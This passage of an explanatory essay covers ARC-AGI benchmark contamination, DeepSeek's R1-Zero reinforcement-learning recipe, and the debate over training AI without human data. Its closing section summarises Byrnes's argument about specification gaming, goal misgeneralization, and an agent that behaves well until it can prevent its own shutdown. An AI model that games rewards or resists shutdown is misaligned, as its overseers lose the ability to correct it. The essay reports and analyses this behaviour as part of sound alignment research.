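A person starting an ARC game has never seen one like it, but nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the same is true of their models. The ARC-AGI-3 formula counts only actions within the game, not earlier practice or training. Chollet's 2019 rules were stricter. Under them, a test should require no more than a human amount of practice or training data, and every large language model has been trained on far more than that.

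Some models also appear to have seen ARC's own puzzles. ARC files record each colour as a number. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data were well represented in its training, though they can't say whether this was deliberate or how much it helped. The public puzzles are meant for training, so knowing the colour code doesn't prove that the model had seen any hidden ones.

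But a company could prepare a model for the test without seeing the hidden puzzles. It could have a model invent similar ones, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that after millions of rounds a model could have practised on something close to almost any puzzle in the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions, by design or by accident. That would be Chollet's second way of buying skill, but at a higher level, because the model still has to reason, though about a kind of problem it knows very well.

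For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, which makes direct practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. The Decoder compares Opus 5's results with those on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits better reasoning, and both explanations could be right.

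### What is left of Chollet's prescription

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues attributed the high scores on the first two versions to models reasoning well only in areas where they already have plenty of knowledge, a limit they said people don't share. They called for methods that separate reasoning from knowledge. Astra's results are harder to explain this way, because the hidden games were meant to be unfamiliar. ARC Prize now calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Chollet's criterion for AGI is that nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

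The scores do count against Chollet's advice to hard-code core knowledge. Nobody is known to have written that knowledge into the best-performing models as rules, and those models scored far higher than the programs that had such rules. Astra even produced something like the language that Chollet wanted programmers to write, using its own compact shorthand for objects, positions, rules and plans in its notes on the games.

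The models' scores don't count against the idea that a general intelligence needs core knowledge. Human data is full of objects, goals and numbers, so pretraining on it may have given the models this knowledge, in some form, well before they saw an ARC game. The scores also can't show that the models are more intelligent than AlexNot or CompressARC by Chollet's definition, which divides skill by experience, because the models have had an enormous amount of experience.

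The small systems are closer to the comparison Chollet wanted. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde's blog post about another small network trained from random weights, argues that ARC remains a good test of learning from little data if we leave out language models, masses of artificial puzzles and human-designed priors. Vakde's network also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. On that set, AlexNot's hand-written core knowledge beat all three small networks, as Chollet would have predicted. But on ARC-AGI-1, two of the networks scored more than twice as high as the hand-written search of 2020, so the advantage of hand-written knowledge depends a good deal on which programs we compare.

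Hand-written knowledge may also be useful as a supplement. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, compared with NVARC's 24.03% in 2025. The two figures come from different hidden sets, so the true gain could be smaller. Improving a model that already solves nine puzzles in ten would also be harder.

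## Reasoning models and the companies that want no human data

The general models that raised ARC scores from late 2024 work through a problem at length before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a way to train such a model that keeps human solutions out of the last stage of training, though not the earlier stages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argue that a model trained to copy human reasoning can do no better than its examples, which often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a learner needs to see. Silver and colleagues had similar reasons for training AlphaGo Zero without human games.

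### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek called the system R1-Zero. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The program gives the network a problem in mathematics, programming or logic and collects 16 answers. It asks only that the network write out its reasoning and then a final answer.
2. A simple checker compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the network's code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
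3. The program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The score in step 3, called the advantage, is

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 answers have the right layout, so only correctness matters, and 4 of them are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training makes every word of a correct answer more likely, including any useless ones. Two other terms in the update rule limit how much a single step can change the network and how far it can drift from a recent copy of itself.

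During 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of several answers, it reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The answers also grew longer, and the network more often checked its work or tried another approach. It suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment".

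### What the network already knew

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights that was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. That is roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13. Guo and colleagues note that the text included a lot of mathematics and code, much of it with the reasoning written out. Some web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this material enabled the network to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by other researchers, also describes the recipe as pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

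The starting point matters because of the update rule. If all 16 answers are wrong in the same way, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the network learns nothing from the problem. A network that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right. A network with random weights, choosing from 100,000 possible tokens, has about one chance in 10^50 of producing a particular ten-token string.

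AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players place their stones at random. In mathematics, two hopeless attempts at a problem both earn no reward, even if one is less bad than the other. Builders could try a long series of problems that starts with trivial ones, but writing that curriculum would also take human knowledge.

### Why R1 got some human examples back

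R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, because it had practised only on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek began training the successor, R1, on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, including some R1-Zero solutions that people had tidied up. Later stages added more examples, as well as rewards from separate networks meant to capture human preferences.

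| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese national olympiad 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred over a rival's answers) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages did little to improve R1's mathematics and may have slightly worsened its science, but they made it far better at following instructions. A reward for reasoning in one language also lowered performance a little, which DeepSeek accepted so that people could read the reasoning. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the human examples alone. Still, the pattern fits the Go comparison, where the network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves but worse at winning.

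### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero still needed people to supply the problems and their solutions. Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed that need in *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one language model invents short programming puzzles and then solves them. For example, a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The model can make three kinds of puzzle from this: predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so nobody has to mark it.

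The model also gets a reward for setting useful puzzles. If it solves its own puzzle every time or never, it gets no reward. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a puzzle it solves once in eight tries earns 0.875. This pushes the model towards puzzles it can only just solve.

Training a 7-billion-weight model this way raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests by 10.2 percentage points. It scored slightly higher than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. That is impressive for self-play, particularly in mathematics, because all the self-play was in programming. But the "zero" in the title refers only to data for this stage of training. Zhao and colleagues started from models already trained on an enormous amount of text and code, and they chose the three kinds of puzzle themselves. Larger starting models gained more, from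 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Zhao also co-wrote the best-known challenge to such results, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Yang Yue, Zhao and their colleagues asked whether the training teaches a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct.

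In a made-up case, a pretrained model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With a single attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the pretrained model has a more than 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found something similar in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their pretrained versions when each had one attempt at a problem, but with more attempts the pretrained versions caught up and usually overtook them. The pretrained models could already solve nearly every problem the trained ones could. Reinforcement learning mostly narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, while training on a stronger model's solutions extended it.

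Other findings from 2025 support this. Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "aha moments" before any reinforcement learning. They also found that a flaw in the update rule makes answers longer, especially wrong ones, so the growing length of R1-Zero's answers doesn't by itself show deeper thought. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points with random rewards, compared with about 29 with correct ones. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, and Mingqi Wu and colleagues suggested in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the score rose because Qwen had probably seen much of the test in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved performance.

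Yue and colleagues' method has a weakness, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also sound, and by that measure the trained models kept their lead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. They report in *ProRL* that it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on in every attempt.

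Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue published the most informative experiment in December 2025, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models from random weights on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do, but not when they were far beyond it. After reinforcement learning, a model could apply a skill in a new setting only if its pretraining had included at least a little of that setting.

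So reinforcement learning can build new skills out of old ones, but in these experiments it needed some existing skills to start from. The experiments don't show how much of what pretraining provides must come from people.

### The case that human data is a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that learning from human data is reaching its limits. They say imitation can make a system competent at many things but cannot produce a theorem or a technology that nobody has thought of, and that AI companies have used up most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. They want systems that learn over years from one continuous stream of experience, as animals do, with data that improve as the systems improve.

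Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on human judgement. Suppose an assistant suggests a cake recipe and an expert rates it by reading it. If the expert always marks down an odd-looking recipe, the assistant can never learn that it is delicious. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward measures a consequence of the recipe. They call this a *grounded* reward, and their other examples include heart rate, exam results and the strength of a material. A grounded reward can come from a person, so their proposal doesn't exclude human data as completely as its reputation suggests.

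They extend the point to reasoning. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People improved on both by testing ideas against the world. This is a convincing argument that a system needs feedback from outside its training text, but it doesn't show that the text is harmful, because the physicists who went beyond Newton had all studied him first.

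Silver and Sutton's own example of the new era used both human data and practice. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through practice.

Sutton took a harder line in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who introduced him as believing that language models are a dead end. Sutton's main complaint was that they do not learn on the job. He also argued that a language model has no goal in the outside world, and so no standard for judging what it does right or wrong. When Patel suggested that pretraining could provide a prior, Sutton answered that a prior has to be a first guess at some truth, and that there is no such truth in predicting what a person would say.

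### Replies from Karpathy and Patel

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that Sutton's animals are not blank either. A zebra can run within hours of birth thanks to evolution. Since nobody can rerun evolution on a computer, Karpathy sees pretraining as a substitute, which he calls "crappy evolution".

Pretraining resembles evolution in sparing the learner a hopeless start, but the two differ greatly in how much information they can pass on. DeepSeek-V3-Base, at one byte per weight, takes up 671 gigabytes, almost 900 times the capacity of the human genome. Evolution can pass on rules for growing a good learner, while pretraining also passes on specific facts, such as the plot of *Hamlet*. In a later interview with Patel, Karpathy made a related distinction between the facts that pretraining puts into a network and the general methods for solving problems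 that it also provides. He thinks the facts may get in the way, and he would like to keep the methods, which he calls a cognitive core, and remove much of the rest.

Patel concedes several points to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He agrees that most of a language model's computing goes to running it, and that it learns nothing while it runs. Its training takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience, and even the reinforcement learning uses exercises that people have designed. But Patel thinks imitation and experience work together. Models trained by reinforcement learning have won gold at the mathematical olympiad, and he argues that nobody could have trained a model to do that starting from random weights. He borrows a comparison between human text and fossil fuel. Both will run out, but he doesn't think that makes it a mistake to use them on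 the way to something better.

He also describes imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model predicts one token and is rewarded according to how good the prediction was. This understates the difference between the two, because pretraining gives the network the right answer after a wrong prediction, whereas R1-Zero's training indicated only that its answer was wrong.

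Rewards can teach a system only a little about the world, but they can be enough for one that is working out the consequences of something it already has. Patel himself says that a model learns very little from each long answer if all it gets back is one reward, and Turing made the same point with his example of a child guessing at "Casabianca". R1-Zero's 5.3 million right-or-wrong signals carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. If the network learned only a hundredth of a bit from each token of pretraining, pretraining supplied nearly 30,000 times as much. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman even though its first 4.9 million games produced only about 600 kilobytes of results, because in principle everything there is to know about Go follows from the rules.

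### Whether pretraining is a knowledge-rich start

R1-Zero and Absolute Zero both relied on human data, because their base systems already contained much of what people have written about mathematics.

But DeepSeek had begun the pretraining itself without anything like the innate machinery on Marcus's list, so supporters of hand-built priors can't claim R1-Zero as a success. Supporters of a blank start can't claim it as another AlphaGo Zero either.

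Sutton's objection that this isn't real knowledge is hard to defend given the results. A good guess at what a mathematician would write next is useful for finding a proof that a checker will accept. His stronger argument is that language models rely on a supply of human knowledge that computing power alone can't increase. In the interview he said they might become another case of his bitter lesson if systems that learn from experience later overtake them.

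### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to test the idea. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was founded in November 2025, and that he wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". By April 2026 it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* lists Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI among the investors. It also reports that Silver calls the planned system a "superlearner" and compares the discovery he hopes for to Darwin's. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, published earlier, during the funding talks, reports that the round would be the largest first round ever for a European company.

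Silver has described the goal in more detail than the method. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, says the company will use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. It will also need a lot of computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will rent Nvidia's newest chips from Google.

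One of the new cofounders, Junhyuk Oh, led a study with Silver at DeepMind that gives some idea of what "self-discovers" could mean. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), a program improved the learning rule itself, based on how well many agents learned with it. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on Atari games and worked well in new environments. If that approach scales, builders could leave out even more of the base system than DeepMind left out of MuZero. But the agents were still playing games that keep score. The company's harder problem is to find environments rich enough to teach a system chemistry or law without people writing down what they know about those subjects.

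### Oak Lab

Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had worked at Keen Technologies, another company trying to build AGI, and The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reports that they left to rethink deep learning entirely. Sutton considers current methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) also gives the 20-watt target.

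Oak Lab wants algorithms that learn "in real time without storing or replaying data", unlike AlphaGo Zero, which trained repeatedly on stored games. Its founders' reason is what they call the big world hypothesis. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, this means that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation, which the agent must keep correcting. The founders also regard training on synthetic data as a big mistake. If they are right about simulators, a company that relies on AlphaZero's methods has a problem, even though Silver and Sutton wrote their manifesto together.

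Sutton described a design for such an agent in a 2025 talk, *The OaK Architecture*. Imagine a robot in a kitchen:

1. It forms a feature of its own that seems worth noticing, such as whether the kettle is full.
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. By practice, it learns a way of doing so and when to stop.
4. It learns to predict what else will change as a result.
5. It uses these predictions to plan, keeps the features that prove helpful, and builds new ones from them.

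This is a direct attempt at the problem Minsky raised, because the robot is supposed to invent its own representations and never run out of them. Sutton acknowledged in the talk that some parts don't yet work reliably, especially networks that can keep learning indefinitely.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024), Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta studied how networks lose their ability to learn new tasks. They trained a network on thousands of picture-sorting tasks in a row. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backprop, keeps resetting a few of the least-used units to random values, and networks trained this way kept learning. Sutton now says the ideas behind it could also fix *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new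 learning wipes out old. But that is a different problem, and resetting units does not obviously protect what a network already knows.

The reports on both companies describe plans, people and funding rather than experiments. Their founders' earlier work is good evidence that a system can learn a game from scratch and that a network can keep its ability to learn. Neither result comes close to showing that a system can start from random weights and acquire general knowledge of the world.

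### What a system would want without human data

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their agents would bring new risks. An agent that pursues a goal on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that doesn't reason in human terms will be harder to understand. R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was a mild example of the second risk.

They also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. They suggest using a neural network to compute the agent's reward from measurements such as a user's heart rate and sleep, and continually adjusting the network based on the user's satisfaction. If an agent told to make paperclips began to use up the world's resources, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used them all. Finally, experiments in the physical world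 take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement. This benefit wouldn't apply to whatever an agent can learn in simulation.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but thinks their plan for controlling it would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he describes two ways a system trained by reward can end up with goals its builders didn't want. One is *specification gaming*, in which the system earns the reward without doing what the builder meant. An agent rewarded for a user's daily steps could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. The other is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the system learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations. Byrnes compares this to the way many people avoid an addictive drug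 because they don't want to become addicted, although the brain's reward system would rate the drug highly. Whoever designed that reward system would see these people as following a goal of their own.

Engineers usually fix such faults by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until a system can plan well enough to foresee being switched off. A system whose goals differ from its builders' will then treat the shutdown as an obstacle, and may behave well until it can prevent it. He also thinks that letting users adjust the reward doesn't help if every reward they can choose leads to bad behaviour when an agent pursues it hard enough.

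Byrnes thinks most people are kind partly because they are born with social drives that make kindness rewarding in itself. Language models mostly behave decently because pretraining makes them act like the people whose text they learned from. An agent trained from nothing by rewards such as profit or exam results would have neither the social drives nor the habit of acting like people. A builder who removes human data to get rid of human errors therefore also removes human decency, and has to put it back through the reward. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write such a reward, because nobody understands the one in the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* he adds that the difficulty will grow, since builders write these rewards in code, not in ordinary language.

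DeepSeek's experience supports part of this. Guo and colleagues avoided using neural networks to reward R1-Zero because models learn to exploit such rewards in large-scale training. For R1, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because they found that using them for longer led to the same exploitation. Silver and Sutton propose this kind of reward for much longer training. They argue that the user's feedback would keep correcting it, but concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

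Byrnes's prediction that such an agent would be indifferent to whether people live or die is much less certain. It depends on the agent becoming a very capable planner while its builders' methods for shaping its goals stay about as crude as they are now. He thinks a suitable reward probably exists and is trying to find one. Until someone does, his argument gives builders a reason to keep human data in the base system, even if a system that starts blank turns out to learn better.
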